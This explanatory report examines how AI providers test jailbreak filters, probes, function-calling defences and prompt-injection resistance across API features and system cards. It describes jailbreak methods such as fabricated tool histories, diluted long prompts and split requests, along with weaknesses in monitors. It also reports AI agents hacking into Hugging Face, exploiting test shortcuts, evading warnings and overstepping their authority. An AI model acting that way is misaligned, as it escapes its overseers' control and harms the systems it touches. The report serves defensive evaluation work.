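Anthropic has published detailed tests of filters for inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, two language models trained as filters. Another model generates training examples from a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The researchers vary these examples by translating and rewording them and by adding known jailbreaks. The output filter updates its verdict after every token, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

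Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports they submitted succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six.

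The prototype was too strict for ordinary use because it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai site. The researchers then built a more permissive version to block information about chemical weapons. In tests, automated attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and less than 5% of the time with them. The filters refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. But the human testers had attacked only the strict prototype, so there is less evidence that the permissive version would stop a determined person.

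Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a chatbot with preset questions, but some of their results are relevant to other channels. None of the most successful reports used many-shot prompts. This is expected from the output-filter argument, because a long input doesn't hide a harmful answer. Participants did better by rewording questions to sound harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to contain enough of the expected details.

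One report appeared to succeed on everything, but only because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had detected harm.

### Reading the answer together with the question

The output filter in that system never saw the question. Suppose a reader asks a model to give each suspect in a detective novel the name of a flower, and then asks who did it. The model replies, "The tulip." If $x$ is the input and $y$ is the output, a filter that sees only $y$ can at best estimate

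$$P(\text{harm}\mid y)=\sum_x P(\text{harm}\mid x,y)\,P(x\mid y),$$

which is an average over all the conversations that could have led to that reply. If one in 10,000 people who receive the reply "The tulip" set up a code and the rest asked about gardening, the average is 0.01%. A filter that blocked the reply would turn away 9,999 gardeners for every spoiler it prevented. A filter that also reads the input can estimate $P(\text{harm}\mid x,y)$, which is close to 1 for the reader with the code and close to 0 for the gardeners.

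Anthropic had trained the separate input filter to catch people setting up codes, but attackers got past it by breaking up their requests. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built an *exchange classifier*, which checks the input, then reads the answer together with the input as the model writes it. To reduce computation, they had a small filter screen every exchange and pass only suspicious ones to a larger filter. In the latest version, the small filter is a *linear probe*, a simple formula applied to activations that the guarded model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation.

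Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions about the same kinds of weapons. The table counts attacks that got answers to more than five of the eight with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. It shows the computation each version uses relative to the separate filters, which are set at 100.

| Filter | Successful attacks | Testers' queries | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
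|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small filter, then large one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then large filter | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many successful attacks per query as the separate filters, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally vulnerable and successes were independent, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about one time in four. The three newer systems together had 8 successful attacks in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a result that good only about one time in twenty. However, Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions between some rounds, so the filters may not account for the whole improvement.

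In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found an attack on the latest version that got answers to all eight questions. The previous version had passed the same test, but experts working outside the bounty programme broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

The latest version refused about one in 2,000 requests in ordinary traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of those were presumably real attacks, so the rate of wrongful refusals is probably lower. But that rate could be much higher among chemists and biologists than across all traffic. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger filters did.

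These testers worked through an API, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes no tests with function calls, format rules or retrieved documents. The design should suit those channels if the filter receives function descriptions and schemas with the input, and arguments with the output, but the published results don't establish that it works there. The evidence for long inputs is partial, because the researchers cut conversations off at 20,000 tokens when they compared probes with other filters, and many-shot prompts can be far longer.

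### When the harmful part is a small share of the text

A filter can read a whole input and still miss the harmful part. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing probe designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

A simple probe scores each token and averages the scores. Suppose that harmful tokens score 5, harmless ones score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above 0. A 50-token prompt with 20 harmful tokens has an average of

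$$\frac{20\times 5-30\times 1}{50}=1.4,$$

so the probe flags it. If the attacker puts the same 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000, the average falls to about −0.99 and the prompt gets through. Using the highest score instead of the average would catch both prompts, but then one harmless token with a freakishly high score could trigger the filter. The researchers' preferred design takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest of those.

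Kramár and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain. The combination made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, though the margin of error was wide. Google now uses similar probes in Gemini, but the ones in the study read only inputs, so they don't provide the protection claimed for output filters. Kramár and colleagues report that their methods did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

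### Defences against fabricated tool histories

Liu and colleagues tested several common defences against their attack, which combines a fictional content-filter project with fabricated function calls and errors. Without any defence, the attack succeeded on 98% of 50 harmful requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Limiting the model's output to 512 tokens reduced the success rate to 96%, and setting the temperature to 0 reduced it to 92%. A system prompt reminding the model to check for harmful requests reduced it the most, to 82%. Screening each input with a separate model reduced it only to 96%, perhaps because the harmful intent is spread over several places.

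All four defences together left the attack's success rate at 78%, but they cut the success rates of two rival attacks from 90% to 44% or less.

The team then wrote FCGuard, a defence specifically for function calling. It is an instruction in the system prompt, not a separate filter, and it tells the model to look for hidden intent across the messages, history, function descriptions, arguments and tool results. The table shows how often the team's own attack and the older one by Wu's team succeeded without and with FCGuard.

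| Model | Fabricated histories | Older function-calling attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% → 84% | 90% → 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% → 0% | 48% → 0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% → 86% | 88% → 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 20% | 84% → 4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100% → 92% | 98% → 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 0% | 26% → 0% |

The zeros may overstate the protection. FCGuard lists disguises for the model to watch for, including a security test, the pretext this attack uses. An attacker who knew about FCGuard would choose another pretext, and Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

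The instruction also makes models less useful. On harmless tasks that looked sensitive, GPT-5.4's refusals rose from 10.2% to 22.7%, and its score fell from 74.0% to 64.2%. GPT-4o's refusals on these tasks rose from 0% to 7.4% with FCGuard, though it remained vulnerable to both attacks.

None of these defences filtered the function arguments, which is the obvious defence if the output-filter argument is right. The study's scoring suggests that such a filter could work. Every success it counted had been judged harmful by a small language model that read the function argument alongside the harmful request, so using that model as a filter would have blocked them all. Kim and colleagues similarly argue that a defender can practically solve jailbreak benchmarks in general by rejecting whatever the judge would mark as unsafe.

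Filtering would be harder in a real system, because the filter wouldn't have the original request stated plainly and would have to let honest developers' function arguments through. Attackers would also start to encode the text. Still, the attack seems to succeed mostly because nothing blocks readable harmful text in an argument, not because the text is hard to recognise.

### Restricting features instead

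A provider can also remove the feature that an attack depends on. The advantage is that a restriction doesn't have to recognise harm. If only the provider can write function descriptions, an attacker can't hide a pretext in one. Each restriction also takes something from honest developers:

| Restriction | What it prevents | What honest developers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function schemas | Pretexts and harmful demands in function descriptions | Connecting the model to their own software |
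| No forced calls | Making the model call a function when it would rather refuse in text | Certainty that a program will get the call it needs |
| No client-written assistant turns | Fabricated histories | Sample answers, and conversations restored from their own records |
| Short outputs | Long harmful instructions | Full-length emails, reports and programs |

How much a restriction helps depends on the model. Fixed schemas might completely stop Liu and colleagues' attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because it worked on that model only through function calls. They would do little to protect Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where the attack also worked in chat.

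Filters and restrictions also affect different people. Anthropic's latest filter refuses one request in 2,000, whereas a ban on custom functions would affect every developer who uses them. However, developers can read about a restriction in the documentation and design around it, but they can't easily plan for a filter that occasionally blocks a harmless request, which might happen often to a toxicology company.

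A provider could combine the two by restricting a feature only when a filter flags a request, for example by making a forced function call optional. Optional calls nearly eliminated the attack by Wu's team on GPT-4o, though they helped less with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the filter flagged an honest developer's request by mistake, the model would usually still make the call, because there would be no reason to refuse it.

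## Whether safeguard tests cover new features when they ship

Filters and refusals need to be tested in each channel they are meant to protect. In 2023, Pelrine and colleagues advised providers to test every new API carefully, even if the model behind it stayed the same. They chose new features for their own tests and left out a code-execution tool because the public had already had months to try it. Providers now publish safety reports, called system cards, with their major models, so outsiders can partly check whether they have followed this advice.

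### Testing the model or testing the product

The case for testing a model only once is that its refusal training is stored in its weights, which are the same in a chat window, an API and an agent. If the model refuses reliably without filters, adding them can only make the product safer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company runs its main tests of harmful requests without its other safeguards to make sure the model's own behaviour is good enough.

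This works only if the bare model behaves the same way in every channel, and often it doesn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every request that Liu's team sent in ordinary chat, then complied with nearly all of them through function calls. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the company supplies safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt. API clients can omit the system prompt, so testing only on claude.ai would overstate how safe the model is against attackers who use the API.

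Fine-tuning is an extreme example of how test results for the original model can mislead, because it changes the weights. Pelrine and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on harmless data, which passed OpenAI's training-data filter, and then sent it 520 harmful requests. The table gives the share of answers that got the maximum harm score.

| Training data | Number of examples | Most harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
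| None | 0 | 0.8% |
| Ordinary instructions and answers | 1,000 | 1.3% |
| Passages from books, to be continued | 10,000 | 34.4% |
| Book passages, then instructions | 11,000 | 80.8% |
| Harmless answers from a safety dataset | 100 | 71.2% |

If the effects of the first two datasets added up, using both would give about 35%. The researchers suspected that the book passages weakened both the model's refusals and its ability to follow instructions, and that the second dataset restored only the latter. A tester who tried each dataset separately would have missed most of the danger.

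Each request in the table came with the opening words of a compliant answer. Without those words, the most dangerous version of the model gave a maximally harmful answer only 3.5% of the time, so it might have passed a quick check that used plain requests.

### Thirty-two configurations

A provider can't test everything a client might do. Five features that are each on or off give $2^5=32$ configurations, and most features have more than two settings. If one of the five has four settings, the total doubles to 64, and testing each configuration with and without filters doubles it again to 128.

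Running a fixed set of requests in 32 configurations is practical. Ten attempts at each of 300 requests would produce 96,000 responses, which another model can score. Searching for new attacks takes far more computation. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, counting only the computation by the model under attack. Repeating that search from scratch in 32 configurations would take 6.4 million GPU-hours, though testers could reduce that by reusing attacks that worked elsewhere.

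Software testers have a standard way to reduce the number of combinations. They choose a small set in which every pair of features appears together at least once, on the assumption that most failures involve one or two features. For five features, six configurations are enough:

| Configuration | Function calling | Retrieval | Long input | Fixed format | Visible reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
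| 1 | | | | | |
| 2 | on | | | on | on |
| 3 | on | on | | | on |
| 4 | on | on | on | | |
| 5 | | on | on | on | |
| 6 | | | on | on | on |

Each feature also appears without each of the others, and the first configuration gives a baseline. The same fixed test now needs 18,000 responses.

The shortcut never combines function calling, retrieval and a fixed format, so it would miss an attack that needs all three. It can also miss a failure caused by two features if a third hides it. Function calling and long inputs appear together only in configuration 4, where retrieval is also on, and An and colleagues found that retrieved documents can stop a jailbreak from working. A tester who saw no problem in configuration 4 might wrongly conclude that function calling and long inputs were safe together.

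A sensible starting point for misuse tests is the configuration that gives the attacker the most control. This is usually the API with no protective system prompt, every feature the client can enable switched on, and the filters set as they are for real customers. Once an attack works there, testers can switch features off one at a time to see which ones it needs.

### How soon the tests came

For each feature, the table lists early research on attacking it and a related test that a developer has published. The second column gives a date by which the feature was available somewhere, though it may have been released earlier.

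| Feature | On offer by | Early public attack research | Related test from a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 2023 | Pelrine and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI's "Search and Function-Calling" injection test, retired by September 2026 |
| Document retrieval | 2023 | Greshake and colleagues, 2023, on other systems | OpenAI's "Connectors" injection test, retired by September 2026 |
| Long context | Early 2024 | Anil and colleagues, 2024 | The same study, which Anthropic published |
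| Structured output | August 2024 | Robust Intelligence, within hours of OpenAI's launch | No dated example |
| Visible reasoning | January 2025 | Kuo and colleagues, 2025 | Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025, on reasoning effort |

Some of these matches are only approximate. OpenAI's two retired tests measured prompt injection, so they don't show whether a client could use the same features for a jailbreak. Going by its name, "Connectors" covered text from connected applications, which is similar but not identical to document retrieval. Zaremba's team varied how long a model reasoned but didn't test the imitated traces that Kuo's team used.

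The first study may also have come earlier than the table shows. Pelrine and colleagues knew of no previous work on attacking OpenAI's function calling, though they mention known vulnerabilities in LangChain, a toolkit that lets language models run code and query databases.

Except for structured output, the dates are too coarse to measure a gap in months. Even exact dates would give the time to publication rather than the time to exploitation, because criminals don't usually publish their methods and researchers often delay publishing theirs. Zhang and colleagues told OpenAI and Google about their attack on structured output in early 2025, but their study is dated 2026. In the meantime, anyone who relied on the literature would have thought the feature was safer than OpenAI and Google knew it to be.

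A developer may test a feature before launch and never publish the result. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as a public summary of an internal report, which contains further details that could help attackers. A feature's absence from a system card is therefore weak evidence that nobody tested it, though it leaves outsiders with no result to examine.

### Misuse tests in recent system cards

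In each of the Astra card's misuse tests below, the attacker is the person sending the requests. Where the last column gives two figures, the second is for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, except in the last row.

| Test | Who ran it | Other safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreak prompts on biology | OpenAI | Off | Refused 97.3% and 98.2% in two sets (Sol: 5.8% and 10.3%) |
| Fixed jailbreak prompts on cyberattacks | OpenAI | Off | Refused 91.5% (Sol: 59.0%) |
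| Jailbreaks over several turns | OpenAI | Off | More resistant than earlier models |
| Harmful biology requests | SecureBio | On | Refused 82.9% (Sol: 66.2%) |
| Search for broadly useful jailbreaks | Four private companies | On | None met the criteria |
| Requests to develop exploits and attack systems, in a new agent product | OpenAI | On | Blocked 92% (also 92% in the existing product) |

Astra shows a very large improvement on fixed jailbreaks, in a comparison that favours it. OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts specifically to beat GPT models, and it warns that low scores for the earlier ones are therefore to be expected. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. This is a good test of new wording, but it may not test new channels, since the descriptions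 of the jailbreak tests mention adversarial prompts and long conversations but not format rules, invented histories or imitated reasoning.

OpenAI did cover some tool use in a separate set of tests. It judged Astra's actions as well as its final answers, including in chats where Astra could act through connected plugins, and found it better than earlier models at avoiding harmful actions. However, the requests came from difficult examples of real use, which are rather different from requests by a client who invents a function to extract text.

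Anthropic also tested Claude Opus 5 for malicious use of agents that write code and operate computers, and for running influence campaigns without human help. So both companies now treat tools as a means of misuse as well as a target for planted instructions, at least when the tools carry out actions, unlike the functions in the attacks by Wu's and Liu's teams, which never ran.

The SecureBio test is useful because it measured the model with its safeguards, as customers use it, and counted both wrongful refusals and failures to refuse. Astra refused more of the requests it should have refused, but the share of harmless requests it allowed fell from 99% to 95.3%. OpenAI's own biology tests of the model without its safeguards also found that it refused slightly more harmless requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

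Results for one model don't carry over to other models in the same family. When OpenAI added the smaller GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026, it ran the fixed jailbreaks again. On one of the biology sets, Astra refused 98.2%, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%. Later models don't always improve, either. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted those models' refusals after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. He describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

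### Prompt-injection tests are more detailed

System cards tend to give more product-by-product detail on attacks that use planted instructions. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separated these results by where the model was working, the number of attempts and whether safeguards were on.

| Setting | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
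| Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Operating a graphical interface, with extended reasoning | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| The same | 200 | On | 57.1% |

A developer who read only the first row would badly misjudge how safe the model is as an office assistant. The two settings differ in more than one way, so the figures don't show whether the graphical interface or the extended reasoning caused the difference. They do show that some targets resisted repeated attacks. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 20 tries about 98% of the time, but more than a fifth of cases still failed after 200.

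The figures for newer models are much lower. In The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the outlet reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. But zero successes in a small test still leave room for some. Setting the probability that $n$ independent attempts all fail to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the success rate $p$:

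$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

For 129 scenarios, the limit is about 2.3%. Even that applies only to attacks like the ones in the test.

In OpenAI's tests with its own automated attacker, Astra resisted 99.79% of planted instructions, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At a failure rate of 0.21%, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. On a set of 1,810 attacks chosen by Gray Swan, the firm behind the public competitions, Astra's estimated attack success rate over 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for Sol. Gray Swan's figure is higher, presumably because the attacks were different.

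The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. This is not enough to rank Claude above Astra, because the Claude and Astra results may come from different versions of the attack set, and companies can run such tests with different safeguards switched on.

OpenAI retired its "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. That is reasonable if harder tests cover the same features. Gray Swan's test includes tool use, so function calling is still partly covered. But readers can no longer compare results for one feature across models, and a fixed test that every model has passed can still catch a later model that fails it.

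### Monitoring that depends on the interface

Some safeguards vary with the feature a client uses. OpenAI added a monitor to Astra that checks its reasoning and actions for signs of *misalignment*, where the model exceeds its user's instructions, for example by deleting files nobody asked it to delete. This monitor is separate from the misuse filters, which check for users seeking dangerous help.

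The misalignment monitor covers OpenAI's Responses API but not Astra in the older Chat Completions API, because the older API doesn't let the model reason and use tools at the same time. Within the Responses API, when requests have no lasting link to a stored conversation, the monitor can still raise an alert, but it can't join the requests into one history or pause the conversation automatically.

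So the same model with the same tools gets weaker supervision when the client manages the conversation. A test that used only stored conversations would measure the monitor only where it works best. This gap matters mainly for accidents, since the monitor isn't designed to stop a malicious client, but the misuse filters could have similar gaps, which only testing in each interface would reveal. OpenAI says it has improved how its safeguards handle context across conversations, which should help against attackers who spread a request over several conversations.

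### An old model in a new product

On September 29, 2026, 26 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI launched *dots*, agents built on the same model. A dot has its own cloud computer, keeps working in the background and contacts its user by text message, email or Slack. Pelrine's team had almost exactly this situation in mind, in which an unchanged model gets new ways to take in text and act.

OpenAI tested dots separately and added the results to the Astra card. In one prompt injection test, the agent received 500 emails in each of 100 runs, 166 of them malicious. None of the 16,600 malicious emails succeeded. In another test, an attacking model repeatedly rewrote a single email based on the agent's responses, and none of its 2,638 attempts succeeded.

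These large numbers make the result look more certain than it is, because emails in the same run share a context and the rewritten emails came from only 100 chains of attempts. If each run or chain counts as one trial, the upper limit is about 3% rather than 3 in 16,600.

Human testers found more weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and when they asked for permission. OpenAI changed the agents' instructions and retested some of the scenarios, and the changes worked in those. It acknowledges that some vulnerabilities remained at launch, but judged them hard to exploit because doing so took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques.

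Other results support the case for testing a model once. OpenAI found that its cybersecurity safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and attacks on systems in both dots and Codex, its coding agent. For high-risk activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. A longer time budget also made little difference to how often Astra tried to get around a warning. The rate was 17.2% with four minutes and 15.0% with a simulated year, though Astra engaged less with the tasks when it had a year.

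Short tests can't show everything a long-running agent does. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority changed, often without anyone telling them. When the number of tasks between the first and the last rose from five to ten, the share of runs with a moderate overstep rose from 8.6% to 19.7%. No run had severe consequences. The tests involved no attacker, but a malicious user or someone who plants an instruction might exploit the same confusion about what is allowed.

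OpenAI carried over Astra's existing ratings for biological and cybersecurity capabilities instead of reassessing them. In cybersecurity this hardly matters, because Astra already had the "Critical" rating. In biology Astra had the lower "High" rating, so in principle a product that lets it work for longer could push it over the next threshold. OpenAI warns that longer runs and different supporting software could bring out abilities that its tests missed. It may have had good reason to think that dots wouldn't change the biology rating, but readers can't confirm that from the published results. The published comparison of the two products' safeguards covers only cybersecurity.

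### What outside testers can see

External tests are more convincing when the testers have enough time and access, both of which vary widely. Two of the researchers behind the imitated-reasoning attack took part in OpenAI's early-access safety testing for o3-mini, and the published paper by Kuo and colleagues is also their final report. Their attack on o3-mini relied on traces from o1, so a programme that tested only the new model might have missed it.

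A safeguard test run at launch may not describe how a model behaves later. The same researchers report that o1 became markedly less likely to refuse after later updates, and that its safeguards could also weaken when the researchers connected from different IP addresses. They suggested that OpenAI might have made trade-offs as it competed with DeepSeek-R1 on reasoning performance and cost, but they had no direct evidence of the cause.

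For Astra, OpenAI gave the four private companies an API that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. Ordinary clients don't get this feedback, so the testers could look for weak points more systematically. They found no jailbreak that met the criteria. These covered how many forbidden requests a jailbreak unlocked and how much it damaged the model's abilities. An attack that worked on a single dangerous request might not have counted, so the result doesn't mean that they found no jailbreak at all.

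OpenAI's own testers could see even more, including the model's full reasoning and the rules its filters follow. Their automated searches found further jailbreaks that made the model help develop exploits, and OpenAI then tried to block them. This extra access could explain why they succeeded where the four companies didn't, but so could differences in computing power, timing or what each group counted as a success. None of the already known cyber jailbreaks produced a working exploit that counted on the benchmark OpenAI used.

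The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra's reasoning could be monitored and found that the API often failed to return reasoning summaries, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute had planned to use the summaries in its own cyber evaluations, so a decision about what customers can see also affected a government test. The institute had limited time and couldn't finish testing Astra as an agent. Its tests covered oversight rather than whether the misuse filters work, and it made no overall claim about how well people could monitor the model.

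Bounty rules similarly affect which attacks testers look for. Anthropic rewarded testers for getting a model to answer set questions about weapons. A tester who used a grammar to get malicious code from the model would not have qualified, so testers had little reason to look for such attacks.

OpenAI has since given outside evaluators more access. According to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. If the agreed scope allows it, they could in principle check what a system card leaves out, such as whether anyone tested the filters on function schemas.

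### What prompts a new test

In OpenAI's recent practice, new models, incidents and new defences can each lead to new tests. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company built a test with very hard hacking problems and a tempting shortcut through the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI also reruns old jailbreaks on new models and tests new defences against adapted versions of the attacks that prompted them.

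Dots are the clearest example of a new product leading to new tests, in this case because of their new tools and ability to keep working. OpenAI prepared an internal safeguards report for them, and its leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, as it had for Astra.

Dots were a major product with their own name and announcement, though. Many of the features that attackers have used look much smaller, such as an option to force a function call, a field that accepts a schema or a new place to put a system message. A company could easily add one of these in a routine API update. If its safeguard testing starts with a new model or a named product, the change may never prompt a new test.

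OpenAI skipped separate tests of GPT-6 Luna for its "Critical" level in biology because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the level beneath. This is sensible for capability tests, since a weaker model is unlikely to pass a harder test. But it would be a poor reason to skip safeguard tests, because a less capable model can be easier to jailbreak, as Luna was on the biology prompts.

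A better rule would base safeguard testing on what a change lets a client do. If the change adds a place to put text, a place to read text or a way to restrict the model's output, the provider would rerun its known attacks through that feature with the production filters on. Changes to billing or speed wouldn't need this. The fixed tests take few enough resources to run on every update, so the provider could save the more intensive searches for new attacks for when a feature gives clients substantially more control.
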